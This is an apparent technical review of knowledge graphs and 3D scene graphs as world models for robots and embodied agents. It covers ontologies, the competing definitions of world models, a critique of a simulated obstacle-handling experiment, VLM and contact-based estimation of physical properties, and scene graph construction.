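# Knowledge graphs as world models for robots and embodied agents: what they add to learned perception and where they fail

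## Knowledge graphs, scene graphs and world models

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts, each stored as a labelled, directed link between two things. A familiar example is Google's Knowledge Graph, launched in 2012, which links people, places and works so that a search for a painter can also bring up the paintings. A robot's cameras and laser scanners return colours and distances. Its learned perception consists of neural networks that turn those readings into labels, outlines or numerical features, and it returns at best a list of what is in view. The robot also needs to know much that is not in view, such as an object's material and purpose or the contents of a closed cupboard. Researchers put such facts in a graph that the robot's software can query alongside perception. They do the same for simulated agents that act in a virtual house or street. Robots and simulated agents together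 are usually called embodied agents.

Some of these researchers call the graph a "world model", a term that others in robotics use for something quite different. We first define the terms with a small example, in which a kitchen contains a cabinet and the cabinet contains a steel bottle.

| Subject | Relation | Object | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| bottle_3 | is_a | Bottle | instance |
| bottle_3 | made_of | steel | instance |
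| bottle_3 | inside | cabinet_1 | instance |
| cabinet_1 | located_in | kitchen_1 | instance |
| Bottle | can_hold | liquid | type |
| steel | has_property | rigid | type |

Each row is a triple of subject, relation and object. The subjects and objects are the graph's nodes, and the relation labels the link between them. Direction matters, since the bottle is inside the cabinet and not the other way round. The rows about bottle_3 and cabinet_1 are instance-level facts, true of one particular thing, while the rows about Bottle and steel are type-level facts, true of a kind of thing. The is_a row connects the two levels. Because bottle_3 is a Bottle, whatever holds for bottles in general holds by default for bottle_3, so nobody has to enter (bottle_3, can_hold, liquid) or a similar row for every other bottle in the house. In *KNOWROB*, Tenorth and Beetz describe a knowledge system they built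 for household robots, which also distinguishes classes from instances and writes every relation as a (Subject, Property, Object) triple.

An attribute is a property stored on a node rather than as a separate, linked node. *CausGround* (2026), a planning method for embodied agents, describes a cup with attributes such as color=blue and graspable=true, and uses relations for facts between objects, such as ON(cup, table). Two cups have separate nodes, which the method can tell apart by their attributes and relations. A material such as steel can be represented as either an attribute or a node. The attribute material=steel is compact, but a steel node can have facts of its own, so that (steel, has_property, rigid) applies to the bottle, the sink and the ladle linked to it.

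An ontology declares the types and relations a graph may use, and the rules that connect them. For the kitchen it might declare that Bottle and Cabinet are both kinds of container, that "inside" links an object to a container, and that anything inside an object is in the same room as that object. With the last rule, software can derive (bottle_3, located_in, kitchen_1) without anyone entering it. *A Survey of Knowledge Representation in Service Robotics* (Paulius and Sun, 2018) adds that the terms should make sense to people as well as to the robot. *RoboBrain* (Saxena, Jain and colleagues, 2014) is less strict. It lets a node be a word, an image, a 3D scan or a set of features from a neural network, and fixes only the list of permitted link types. This makes it easy for other laboratories to contribute, but a node has no declared meaning, only the meaning its connections give it.

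### Facts about kinds and facts about one place

A general knowledge graph consists mostly of facts about types, like the rows about Bottle and steel. It has no coordinates, because a type such as Bottle has no location. A 3D scene graph represents the objects, rooms and relations in one real place. *3D Scene Graphs* (Rotondi, Argenziano and colleagues, 2026) ties every node to the part of a 3D map that it occupies, so bottle_3 has a position, a bounding box and perhaps a shape. Links record that one object stands next to another, or that a switch controls a lamp, and many versions arrange the nodes in layers, from building to room to object. In this literature, "ontology" often means little more than that arrangement. *Structured Interfaces for Automated Reasoning with 3D Scene Graphs* (2025), for example, uses the word for what each layer contains and the attributes that nodes and links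 may have.

The survey *Graphs Meet AI Agents* (2025) treats scene graphs and knowledge graphs as separate categories, and they fail in different ways. People write general knowledge graphs by hand or extract them from text. A correct fact about a type of object stays correct for years, but it may not hold for exceptions, such as a bottle with a hole in it. Software builds a scene graph from one robot's sensor readings, and its facts become outdated as the scene changes. For example, (bottle_3, inside, cabinet_1) stops being true when someone takes the bottle out.

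Most household errands need both a scene graph and a general knowledge graph. Suppose a person asks for something to carry water in. The scene graph has a node bottle_3 with a label and a position, but only the general graph has the fact (Bottle, can_hold, liquid). To connect the two, perception classifies the object, the label is matched to a type in the ontology, and an is_a link then connects the node to everything the general graph holds about that type. Tenorth and Beetz did this with laser scans of a kitchen. Their software cut the scan into objects, classified each one as a cupboard, a dishwasher and so on, and entered it as an instance of the matching class with its size and position. The robot could then look for objects by function. *Generating Actionable Robot Knowledge Bases* (2025) connects newer 3D scene graphs to robot ontologies in the same way.

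A wrong class label links an object to the wrong knowledge. In *RecipeMasterLLM* (Bozcuoğlu and Liu, 2025), a fine-tuned language model wrote triples for the order "Serve me a drink" in a simulated apartment. From a scene with a vase, a strawberry, an apple, a mug and a pair of headphones, the model sensibly picked the mug, but its triples labelled the mug a DrinkingBottle and the table a Bed-PieceOfFurniture. The robot may well still serve the drink, but a later query for beds would return a table.

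All these graphs descend from semantic networks, in which labelled links connect concepts. Edgar Schneider, an Austrian linguist, coined "knowledge graph" in 1972, and in the late 1980s the universities of Groningen and Twente ran a project of that name on semantic networks with a small fixed set of relations. Others defined the term differently. The survey *Knowledge Graphs* (2020) lists early versions with weighted links, one based on a Bayesian network, and one that traces how knowledge flows through an organisation. Tenorth and Beetz brought knowledge graphs to robots with KnowRob in 2009. *A World Wide Web for Robots* (Waibel, Beetz and colleagues, 2011) then presented RoboEarth, an online database through which robots would share objects, maps and task descriptions, with a reasoning service based on KnowRob. By November 2014 RoboBrain had about 45,000 nodes and 100,000 links, drawn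 from several robotics projects and from sources such as WordNet, Freebase and parts of Wikipedia. Scene graphs originated separately in computer vision, where they described single images until *3-D Scene Graph* (2019) and *3D Scene Graph* (2019) extended them to three dimensions. Language models have since been used both to reason over graphs and to build them. SayPlan, one of the systems in *Graphs Meet AI Agents*, uses a language model to search a scene graph and refine its plan with feedback from a simulator, and *GSR* (2026) fine-tunes a language model to reason over a 3D scene graph. Engineers wrote most of RoboEarth's facts by hand, and Bozcuoğlu and Liu want a language model to take over that work.

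### Three things called a world model

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry working models of the world in their minds and try out actions on them before acting. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the modern term "world model" to Craik. The term now has at least three meanings.

One meaning of "world model" is a record of the present state. *A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments* (Giberna, Fernandez-Cortizas and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the robot's internal representation of its surroundings, and describes a 3D scene graph as a persistent memory that the robot can query. Waibel and colleagues also use the term this way, for the shared map that 1,000 Kiva Systems warehouse robots navigated by. In the kitchen example, this record is the set of rows about bottle_3 and cabinet_1.

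Others use "world model" to mean a store of general regularities. *Knowledge Graphs as World Models for Semantic Material-Aware Obstacle Handling* (Bheemaiah and Yang, 2025) uses the term for a graph that links types of road obstacle, such as a plastic bag or a shopping cart, to properties such as density and elasticity. The graph applies to any street and doesn't describe a particular one.

The strictest use reserves the term for a predictor, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) writes it as

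$$\widehat{W}_{t+1} = F(W_t, A_t), \qquad W_{t+1} = U(\widehat{W}_{t+1}, o_{t+1}),$$

where $W_t$ is the internal representation at time $t$, $A_t$ the action, $F$ the transition model that makes the prediction, and $U$ an update that corrects the prediction in the light of the new observation $o_{t+1}$. Let $W_t$ contain (bottle_3, inside, cabinet_1), and let the action be to take the bottle out and put it on the counter. $F$ should then return a state without that triple and with (bottle_3, on, counter_1) in its place. If the camera shows the bottle on the floor, $U$ puts the record right.

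Much of current robot learning counts only predictive models as world models. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) excludes any module that only encodes the present, such as an object detector. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) does not count a model as a world model just because it generates plausible future video.

By this standard, a plain knowledge graph is not a world model. Its instance-level facts describe the present state and its type-level facts describe regularities, but the six triples do not determine the state of the kitchen after the robot has moved the bottle. A graph can still serve as the $W$ in the equation, since *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) allows the predicted state to consist of pixels, learned features, objects or symbols. But the graph lacks $F$, which has to come from rules that give each action's preconditions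 and effects, or from a model that learns how graphs change.

Even looser definitions of "world model" make less room for knowledge graphs than one might expect. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* puts understanding ahead of prediction, which seems to allow for a store of facts, but it also proposes reserving the term for systems that model transitions and produce testable predictions. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it matters because evidence for one sense of the term doesn't carry over to another. An experiment in which a graph helps a robot find a bottle doesn't show that the robot can predict what will happen when it pours.

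The predictive models that attract the most attention are learned and contain no triples. Some predict pixels. Genie 3, from Google DeepMind, generates an environment frame by frame in response to the user's movements. Others predict a latent state, a list of numbers into which a neural network compresses each observation. Dreamer computes the next list from the current one and the action, and trains its behaviour on the sequences it predicts. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* credits pixel prediction with visual fidelity and the ability to learn from internet video, but faults it for heavy computation and for errors that accumulate over long sequences, in which objects may fail to persist. Latent prediction needs little enough computation to try out many futures, but it can lose details that matter and is harder to inspect. *Embodied AI Agents*, by Fung, Bachrach and colleagues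 at Meta (2025), argues that models that generate the next pixel or word take in too much detail and still miss what planning requires. Neither pixel nor latent models store facts as entries that can be looked up, such as the material of bottle_3.

### The case for a graph

When a cabinet door closes, the bottle inside disappears from every camera image. A robot that acts on the current image alone loses track of the bottle, but a knowledge graph still holds the triple (bottle_3, inside, cabinet_1). RoboEarth keeps records of this kind. Its entry for an object named Bottle2342 gives the object's type, depth, width and height. A separate entry for a detection event points to the bottle and holds its position and orientation, the time of the sighting and the recognition model that made it. Waibel and colleagues point out that software can use the time stamp to calculate how uncertain the position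 has become since. A latent state can also carry information about hidden objects, and *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* expects any useful state to do so. The graph's advantage is that a program can look up bottle_3 by name next week and get one fact back.

People can also read and change the facts in a knowledge graph. RoboBrain let users approve or disapprove a concept on a web page, add or delete nodes and links in a graph viewer, or give physical feedback on the robot itself. Each node and link had an estimated probability of being correct, based on how far the system trusted the source and on user feedback. Wang and colleagues note that compact latent models, by contrast, can hide the physical structure needed for inspection and safety-critical use. The graph's advantage shrinks as it grows, because nobody reads 100,000 links and people correct mainly the facts they have a reason to look at.

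In 2011, Waibel and colleagues argued for sharing knowledge across robots because most robot data depended on specific hardware, so only identical machines could reuse it. In their planned proof of concept, robot A learns to bring a hospital patient a drink and uploads the bottle's recognition model, the location of the bed and the steps of the task. Robot B, with different hardware and perhaps in a different room, downloads all this as a starting point, and a reasoning service checks whether B has the sensors and abilities that the task needs. The general fact that bottles stand upright is useful in any hospital, but the fact that Bottle2342 stood on a certain cupboard is useful only in that room and only until someone moves the bottle.

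Advocates' most distinctive claim is that knowledge graphs can supply properties that sensors do not show. Bheemaiah and Yang give a driving example. An empty plastic bag and a rigid box can both register as an obstacle in the lane, and a car should drive over the bag and steer around the box, yet cameras, laser scanners and radar do not measure how easily a thing deforms. A human driver infers this from the type of object. A graph can supply the same knowledge once perception has identified the type, without training images of collisions with bags. But the lookup returns what is typical of the type, and some types are more informative than others. Knowing that an object is a plastic bag gives the car nearly all the information it needs, whereas knowing that an object is a bottle does not even determine its material, because bottles come in steel, glass and plastic, and paint can make the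 three look alike. The triple (bottle_3, made_of, steel) therefore cannot be inferred from (bottle_3, is_a, Bottle). Somebody has to enter it, or the robot has to recognise a narrower type or find out by touch.

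## Looking up physical properties by object type

The simplest use of a knowledge graph is to look up properties by type, as in the example of the plastic bag on the road. A detector, a neural network that finds and names objects in an image, outputs an object's type and size. The graph returns stored properties such as mass, density and elasticity, and a rule combines them with the current situation to choose an action.

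Bheemaiah and Yang built a lookup of this kind for a simulated car. Their graph takes an obstacle's type and size as input. It links the type to an expected mass, either heavy or light, and to a malleability, density and elasticity, each high or low. The size determines whether the obstacle fits under the car. These nodes link to the expected impulse of a collision, roughly how hard the blow would be, and to the risk of damage to the tyres or underside. A separate node records whether the car can change lanes. The possible actions are to change lanes, brake suddenly or drive on. Bheemaiah and Yang based the links between properties on common tendencies, for example that malleable materials are often less dense, and they acknowledge exceptions.

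They work through the case of a plastic chair. The graph lists it as light, malleable, low in density and elasticity, and too big to pass under the car. Its low mass implies a low impulse. If the neighbouring lane is free, the car drives around the chair. If other vehicles block that lane, the car brakes suddenly, because a sharp edge might puncture a tyre. (The example assumes that nobody is following close behind.)

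*Semantic Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs for Material-Aware Obstacle Handling in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) presents the same work under a title without the term "world model". The graph comes closest to predicting the result of an action in its node for expected impulse, which has one value for a whole type of object.

### Fifteen obstacles in a driving simulator

Bheemaiah and Yang tested the graph in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They put 15 static obstacles on the road, including a cola can, a traffic cone, a garden gnome and a shopping trolley. The car drove towards each one twice, once with the neighbouring lane free and once with other vehicles blocking it. They ran the tests with CARLA's default autopilot and again with a program that switched the autopilot off at each obstacle and used the graph to choose the action.

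Bheemaiah and Yang entered each obstacle's name and dimensions directly instead of using a detector, so the experiment tests the stored properties and the rules under perfect recognition. A car that had to recognise the obstacles itself would probably do worse.

The graph changed the outcome in five of the 30 comparisons:

| Obstacle | Neighbouring lane | Default autopilot | With the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
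| Plastic chair | blocked | collide or stop | sudden braking |
| Shopping cart | blocked | collide or stop | sudden braking |
| Trash can | free | collide or stop | lane change |
| Watering can | free | collide or stop | lane change |
| Plastic bag | free | lane change | collide or stop |

The abstract reports emergency stops in 13.3% more cases and a 6.6% higher success rate in lane changes. The 13.3% is two obstacles out of 15. The 6.6% is a net gain of one, since the car changed lanes for eight obstacles with the graph and seven without it. The abstract also mentions that the car changed lanes for traffic cones, but the autopilot did that too.

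Both systems faced the same obstacles, so an exact paired test (McNemar's test) is appropriate. It uses only the obstacles that the systems handled differently and checks whether those differences lean one way more than coin tosses would. With the lane blocked, two obstacles differed, both in the direction of braking. Two coin tosses agree half the time, so p = 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5. With the lane free, three obstacles differed, two towards a lane change and one away from it. Three tosses always split at least as unevenly as two to one, so p = 1.0. At least six obstacles would have to differ for p to fall below the conventional 0.05, and if exactly six did, all would have to differ in the same direction.

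Counting lane changes is a slightly unfair measure of the graph's benefit, because Bheemaiah and Yang wanted the car to drive over the plastic bag. If all three differences count as improvements, p falls to 0.25. It is hard to tell whether they were improvements, because "collide or stop" covers both hitting an obstacle and halting in front of it. The experiment also did not include a rule that used size alone. Bheemaiah and Yang noticed that the autopilot tended to change lanes for the larger obstacles, so such a rule might have reproduced some of the gains without any material properties.

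The paper's text sometimes contradicts its results table. In the table, the autopilot failed to change lanes for eight obstacles when the lane was free, but the text lists only seven, omitting the trash can. The closing summary swaps the two conditions, so the emergency stops appear to happen when the lane is free. It also attributes one of the extra lane changes to a piece of garbage, while the table attributes it to the watering can. These look like mistakes made in writing up the results.

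The plastic chair is a more serious problem because the paper describes it inconsistently. It has low elasticity and a low expected impulse in the description of the method, but in the results Bheemaiah and Yang attribute the emergency stop to its high elasticity and the strong impact they expect from it. This was one of the two emergency stops, and a reader cannot tell which stored values produced it. Bheemaiah and Yang also do not explain why the car braked for the shopping cart but not for the shopping trolley.

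The clearest failure was the garden gnome. Bheemaiah and Yang had classified it as a doll, with a low expected impact and little risk to the wheels or underside, but the gnome in CARLA was hard and dense. When the car drove into it, the gnome stayed intact and lodged underneath, and the car swerved and almost left its lane. Correcting the entry for gnomes would make it wrong for a soft toy gnome of the same size.

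### How much a label reveals about one object

The gnome is an instance of a general limit. Let $X$ be the true property of the object in front of the robot, such as whether it is rigid. Let $L$ be the label from the detector, and $g(L)$ the property that the graph returns for that label. The graph returns the same value for every object with the same label, so $g(L)$ can depend on $X$ only through $L$. A standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

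$$I(X; g(L)) \le I(X; L),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Whatever the graph returns about this particular object, it cannot carry more information than the label already did. The same holds when the detector also reports a size, with $L$ standing for the label and size together.

The lookup can still be useful, since a rule-based controller cannot act on the label "plastic bag" until the graph connects bags with softness. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes a similar point with encrypted messages. In the standard theory, an intercepted message contains full information about an opponent's plans, even though it doesn't help anyone who cannot decrypt it. Computation can therefore create usable information for an agent with limited computing power. By the same reasoning,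 the graph helps a controller that has no knowledge of bags much more than it helps a robot that already runs a model trained on text about them. The lookup gives neither one a new observation of the bag.

A numerical example shows how the errors add up. Suppose the detector names the right type 90% of the time, and 80% of the objects of each type share the property that the graph stores for it. Suppose also that the property has only two values, such as rigid and soft. When the label is right, the lookup is right with probability 0.8. When the label is wrong, the stored value belongs to another type and fits the object with some probability $q$, so that

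$$P(\text{correct}) = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times q.$$

If the wrong type always has the same stored value as the right one, $q$ is 0.8 and the lookup is right 80% of the time. If it always has the opposite value, $q$ is 0.2 and accuracy falls to 74%. In the middle case, accuracy is 77%. If rigid and soft objects are equally common, 77% accuracy gives about 0.22 of the one bit needed to tell whether an object is rigid or soft. A perfect detector would raise accuracy only to 80% and the information to 0.28 bits.

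Narrower types can help more. Splitting "bottle" into "steel flask", "glass bottle" and so on might raise agreement within a type from 80% to 95%, which would improve the middle case from 77% to about 90%. But narrower types are harder to tell apart in an image. If the detector's accuracy drops to 70% as a result, the lookup is right only about 81% of the time, so most of the gain is lost.

Looking up several properties does not get around the limit either, because the values all come from the same label and are likely to be wrong together if the label is wrong. Bheemaiah and Yang argue that the chair's low density and high malleability cross-validate the conclusion from its low mass and make that conclusion highly reliable, but the three values would still agree if the label were wrong.

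### Estimating the property from the image

An image shows details of an object that its label doesn't, such as its proportions, its wear, or the level of liquid in a clear bottle. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, can use these details along with general knowledge from its training. It could therefore estimate physical properties more accurately than a lookup by object type, and it needs no hand-written graph.

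In *PhysQuantAgent*, Yokomizo, Miyanishi and colleagues (2026) measured how well VLMs estimate mass. They filmed about 300 everyday objects from all sides with a phone that also records depth, and weighed nearly all of them on a digital scale. The objects ranged from about 1 gram to 5 kilograms, with a median of 80 grams. Each estimate's score is the smaller of the true and estimated masses divided by the larger, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 means wrong by a factor of two. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.721 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.778. For an 80-gram object, a score of 0.778 means an estimate of about 62 or 103 grams. Marking the object with a box in the image raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score to 0.806.

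The VLMs outperformed NeRF2Physics, an earlier method that reconstructs an object's 3D shape, infers its material with a language model, and multiplies volume by density. A VLM can do a similar calculation in words. To estimate the mass of kitchen tongs, one model started from their typical length, estimated a volume of 100 cubic centimetres, assumed a density of 1.2 grams per cubic centimetre for nylon and silicone, and got 0.12 kilograms. Much of this is a lookup by object type, using facts stored in the network's weights. The extra visual hints could mislead the models. Lasers pass through glass, so depth readings exaggerate the size of transparent objects, and the cross-sections that an image generator drew sometimes showed things that were not there.

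VLMs do worse when an object is unusual for its type. *PhysCaP* (Lin, Chen et al., 2026) tested a VLM's mass estimates on five objects weighing between 13 and 963 grams, including an empty can. From the image alone, the estimates were off by 151.5 grams on average. Adding the object's name, the input a graph would use, gave an average error of 217.4 grams. Adding the raw joint torques from the robot lifting the object instead gave 193.0 grams, and adding both gave 134.5 grams. None of these additions significantly improved on the image alone. The VLM substantially overestimated the empty can's mass, as one would expect if it were estimating the mass of a typical can. In the robot's task, the empty can was 193 grams lighter than the lightest full one, so errors of this size make the empty can hard to identify.

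*TouchBench* (Zeng, Kou and colleagues, 2026) separated visible from hidden properties more carefully. The researchers filmed five people handling everyday objects and asked VLMs to compare two clips, for example to decide which bottle held more liquid. Some clips showed the answer, as with a transparent bottle, while in others the bottle was opaque or the hand covered the surface. Four VLMs, including Claude Opus 5, averaged 66.4% when the property was visible and 49.8% when it was hidden, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers swapped the order of two clips with a hidden property, the models picked the same clip both times in only 32% to 49% of cases.

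Training on video of other people raised one model's accuracy on the hidden properties to 67.4%. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the model learned indirect visual clues, such as the thickness of a stretched bundle of elastic bands. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, since an image can contain clues that its label lacks. But neither an image nor a label helps distinguish the hidden properties of two identical opaque bottles standing on a table.

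### Lifting, pushing and pressing

Contact with the object is a new observation, so the limit on lookups does not apply to it. Lin and colleagues weigh an object by lifting it. The robot arm raises its gripper 15 centimetres, once empty and once holding the object, and records the torque at each joint. The difference between the two recordings, $\Delta\tau$, comes from the object's weight, and the mass follows as

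$$\hat m = \frac{J_z \cdot \Delta\tau}{g\,|J_z|^2}.$$

Here $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and $J_z$ describes how strongly a vertical force at the gripper loads each joint in the arm's current pose. On the five objects that the VLM had misjudged, the formula's estimates were off by 38.1 grams on average, about a quarter of the VLM's error from the image. The VLM also had torque readings, so the improvement came from calculating with them explicitly.

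An error of 38 grams is still large for small objects. Half of Yokomizo and colleagues' objects weigh 80 grams or less, and for a typical one, estimating the weight from an image may well be more accurate than measuring it by joint torque. *IMBench* (2026), a benchmark for robotic manipulation, includes a task of sorting three identical-looking cubes of 50, 100 and 200 grams by lifting them. A label or an image cannot distinguish the cubes, and joint torques with errors of about 38 grams might often confuse the two lightest. The task assumes the robot has a force sensor in its wrist.

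Friction is harder to measure than mass. When a robot pushes an object slowly across a table, the force it needs is $\mu m g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $m$ the mass, so the push gives only the product of the two. A 5-kilogram computer monitor with rubber feet and a friction coefficient of 0.64 takes the same force to push as a 10-kilogram object with a coefficient of 0.32. Hyland, Xiao and Onal (2026), in *Multi-Modal Non-Prehensile Estimation of Physical Parameters via Press-and-Pull Tipping*, separate friction from mass by adding a second action. After the push, the robot presses down on the top of the object and pulls, so that the object tips slightly about its bottom edge. Friction at that edge has no lever arm and drops out of the torque balance, which gives the mass and the height of the centre of mass. Dividing the pushing force by the weight then gives the friction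 coefficient.

To estimate physical properties, the robot tipped a hollow acrylic box, a heart-shaped block, a flashlight and a monitor ten times each. For the flashlight, the estimated mass was 0.396 kilograms against a true 0.387, and the friction coefficient was 0.234 against 0.240. For the monitor, the mass was 5.27 kilograms against 5.04. The largest error was 15.1%, for the height of the heart-shaped block's centre of mass. That block weighs only 239 grams, and the robot had to press hard relative to its weight. The method requires a force sensor in the wrist and a reasonably rigid object with an accessible top.

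*PhyPush* (Fujii, Figueredo and colleagues, 2026) estimates an object's mass and friction from only one push, without a force sensor. The push is fast enough to accelerate the object, so the start of the motion depends on mass and the steady sliding afterwards depends on friction. A neural network trained on simulated pushes of a cube estimates both quantities from the speed of the robot's hand. Training covered masses from 0.2 to 2 kilograms and friction coefficients from 0.15 to 0.5. Inside that range the normalised error was 0.024 for mass and 0.054 for friction. Outside it, with masses up to 3 kilograms and coefficients up to 0.7, the errors rose to 0.146 and 0.153. Fujii and colleagues then used the network on a real robot, without further training, with 47 combinations of object and surface. On the cube it tended to underestimate mass and overestimate friction. The two errors partly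 cancel in the product of friction coefficient and mass, $\mu m$, which is the quantity a push reveals most directly.

Touch data helps VLMs judge some hidden properties but not others. Zeng and colleagues recorded pressure with a glove while people handled the objects, and gave the VLMs a text summary of the readings. Accuracy on the hidden properties rose from 49.8% to 62.9%. After fine-tuning, accuracy was 73.1% with video and touch, and 67.4% with video alone. The gains were largest for how firmly a ball was inflated, and substantial for how full a bottle was. Touch did not help with phone vibration, because the glove takes only 98 readings a second. It also hardly helped the models judge a single object, as opposed to comparing two. A model can tell which of two balls is firmer by comparing their peak forces, but to call one ball firm it needs to know what force a properly inflated ball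 produces. A knowledge graph could store such reference values for each object type, although *TouchBench* does not test that.

Even hard and soft materials can be difficult to tell apart when they are unfamiliar. In *RCT* (2026), a robot pressed touch sensors against 122 industrial materials, and classifiers trained on the readings did little better on new materials than always guessing the more common answer.

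Touching an object also takes time and can do harm. *Active Visual Perception* (2025) warns that a robot may damage an object, move it to where it is harder to see, or change it irreversibly. It recommends physical probing only when the robot cannot safely get the evidence by moving its camera and the expected information is worth the disturbance. A car approaching an obstacle at speed cannot probe it, because touching it would be the very collision the car has to decide about. The car has to rely on a stored property or an estimate from the image.

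### Using stored knowledge together with measurement

In a kitchen, where a robot can touch objects, general knowledge can help it choose which ones to measure. Lin and colleagues asked their robot to find the empty can among four drink cans, two sealed and two open with straws in them. A version of the system that weighed the cans in order lifted all four and took 397 seconds. The full system used a VLM to rule out the sealed cans, lifted only the two open ones and took 257 seconds. With four avocados, it skipped the two green ones and squeezed the two dark ones, only one of which was ripe. All four had the same label, so a lookup by type would have returned the same firmness for each. Knowing that green avocados are unripe halved the number of squeezes, but the robot still had to squeeze the dark ones to tell which was ripe.

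Stored knowledge can also serve as a first estimate that measurement corrects. In *Phys2Real*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) had a robot push a T-shaped block to a target position. They had attached a small metal weight to the block, which moved its centre of mass and changed how it turned when pushed. They compared several ways of giving the control program the position of the centre of mass. They also tested a program without this input, which they had trained in simulation on many different positions of the weight.

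| Source of the centre of mass | Successes, weight at top | Successes, weight at bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None (trained on varied weights) | 5 of 21 | 19 of 24 |
| VLM estimate from images | 1 of 21 | 22 of 24 |
| Estimate from the pushes so far | 3 of 21 | 19 of 24 |
| VLM and pushes combined | 12 of 21 | 24 of 24 |
| True value | 19 of 21 | 23 of 24 |

With the weight at the bottom, the VLM's estimate was about 1.5 centimetres off, which was still good enough. With the weight at the top, where the task is harder, the estimate was off by 2.1 centimetres and the robot succeeded once in 21 attempts. It succeeded five times with no estimate, although that is a small difference on so few trials. A lookup that returns the typical centre of mass for an object type would run the same risk with an unusual object.

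The combined version did much better because it weighted each estimate $\theta$ by how certain it was:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\theta_{\text{vlm}}/\sigma_{\text{vlm}}^2 + \theta_{\text{push}}/\sigma_{\text{push}}^2}{1/\sigma_{\text{vlm}}^2 + 1/\sigma_{\text{push}}^2}.$$

Each $\sigma$ is the uncertainty of the corresponding estimate. For the block with the weight at the top, the VLM gave 4.0 centimetres with an uncertainty of 1.4. If pushing the block then gives 6.0 centimetres with an uncertainty of 0.7, the combined estimate is 5.6, close to the true value of 6.1 centimetres. When the robot has no useful contact with the block, the uncertainty of the pushing estimate rises and the VLM's estimate counts for more.

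A knowledge graph could replace the VLM in this formula only if it stored a spread of values for each type as well as a typical value. The nodes in Bheemaiah and Yang's graph hold only "high" or "low", so a program that managed to measure the gnome would have no basis for deciding how far to trust the measurement over the graph.

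## Building the graph from sensor data

Bheemaiah and Yang typed each obstacle's name and size into their simulation. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has to use its own sensors to work out every object's name, size, position and relations to other objects. Software usually does this in steps, from outlining objects in single images to naming the relations between them. Each step treats the previous step's output as correct, so a bad outline in one image can lead to a false fact about the room.

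### What a 3D scene graph contains

Research groups have built scene graphs in many forms, and Rotondi and colleagues cover them with one definition:

$$\mathcal{G} = (\mathcal{V}, \mathcal{V}_g, \mathcal{V}_f, \mathcal{E}, \mathcal{E}_f, [\mathcal{L}]).$$

$\mathcal{V}$ is the set of nodes, such as bottle_3, cabinet_1 and kitchen_1. The function $\mathcal{V}_g$ grounds each node by returning the points of the 3D map that the thing it represents occupies, such as the points on the surface of bottle_3. The function $\mathcal{V}_f$ returns a node's features, which can be geometric, like the centre and the bounding box, or semantic, like a label, a material, a written description or a list of numbers from a neural network.

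$\mathcal{E}$ is the set of directed links, and $\mathcal{E}_f$ returns the features of each link. The triple (bottle_3, inside, cabinet_1) is a link from bottle_3 to cabinet_1 with the feature "inside". Two nodes can have several links between them. For example, a handle can be part of a cabinet and also open it. $\mathcal{L}$, which is in brackets because it is optional, sorts the nodes into layers, such as objects on one layer and rooms on a higher one. Any part of the definition may also change over time, as when a door opens, someone fills the bottle, or an object moves between two visits.

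### From images to objects

*ConceptGraphs* (Gu, Kuwajerwala et al., 2023) describes a construction method that later work often uses as a baseline. Its input is a sequence of colour images, each with a depth image, which gives the distance to the surface at every pixel, and the camera's pose (its position and orientation). A segmentation network called Segment Anything outlines every region that looks like a separate object, without naming it. A second network, CLIP, trained to match images with text, turns each region into a list of numbers. Regions that look alike get similar lists.

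The software then lifts each outline into 3D. A pixel at image position $(u, v)$ with depth $d$ corresponds to the point

$$p = R\,\big(d\,K^{-1}(u, v, 1)^\top\big) + t,$$

where $K$ describes the camera's lens, $R$ its orientation and $t$ its position. All the pixels inside an outline together give a cloud of 3D points. The formula also shows how much depends on the camera pose. If $R$ is wrong by one degree, an object three metres away ends up about five centimetres from its true place.

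Next comes data association, the decision whether a new point cloud belongs to an object already in the graph. For each stored object that overlaps the new cloud, the software adds two scores:

$$\phi = \phi_{\text{geo}} + \phi_{\text{sem}}.$$

$\phi_{\text{geo}}$ is the share of new points that lie within 2.5 centimetres of a point in the stored cloud. $\phi_{\text{sem}}$ measures how similar the two lists of numbers are, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the highest sum of the two scores for any stored object exceeds 1.1, the software merges the new cloud into that object. Otherwise it creates a new node.

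This rule can merge two objects into one or split one object into two. Suppose the graph already contains a steel bottle, and an identical bottle touching it comes into view. The two look so alike that $\phi_{\text{sem}}$ might be 0.95, so an overlap of only 0.15 is enough to merge them. If both bottles are 7 centimetres wide, about a third of the second one's surface lies within 2.5 centimetres of the first, and the software records a single bottle. Now suppose the camera views a sofa from the front and, after a gap, from behind. The two point clouds hardly overlap and $\phi_{\text{sem}}$ can't exceed 1, so the total stays below the threshold and the sofa gets two nodes. Moving the camera slowly around the sofa avoids this, because each view overlaps the one before. No single threshold prevents both errors, because raising it would separate more bottles but also split more sofas.

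When the software merges a new sighting into an object, it pools their points and averages their feature vectors, giving every sighting equal weight. After the software has processed all the images, the vision-language model LLaVA describes each object once for each of its ten best views, and GPT-4 condenses the ten descriptions into one caption.

### From objects to links

A room with 50 objects has 1,225 possible pairs, and asking a language model about every pair would be slow. ConceptGraphs therefore considers only pairs whose bounding boxes overlap. From these it keeps a spanning tree, the smallest set of links that connects the objects, which here has at most 49 links. GPT-4 then receives the captions and positions of each remaining pair and names the relation, such as "a on b" or "b in a", with a short explanation. It can also name relations that are not spatial, for example that a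 backpack may be stored in a closet.

This procedure drops many true facts. A bottle that stands on the counter and leans against the toaster may keep only one of the two links. A light switch by the door and the lamp on the ceiling do not overlap, so GPT-4 never receives them as a pair. GPT-4 also receives only text at this stage, so it cannot check its answer against the images.

### Fixed labels or open vocabulary

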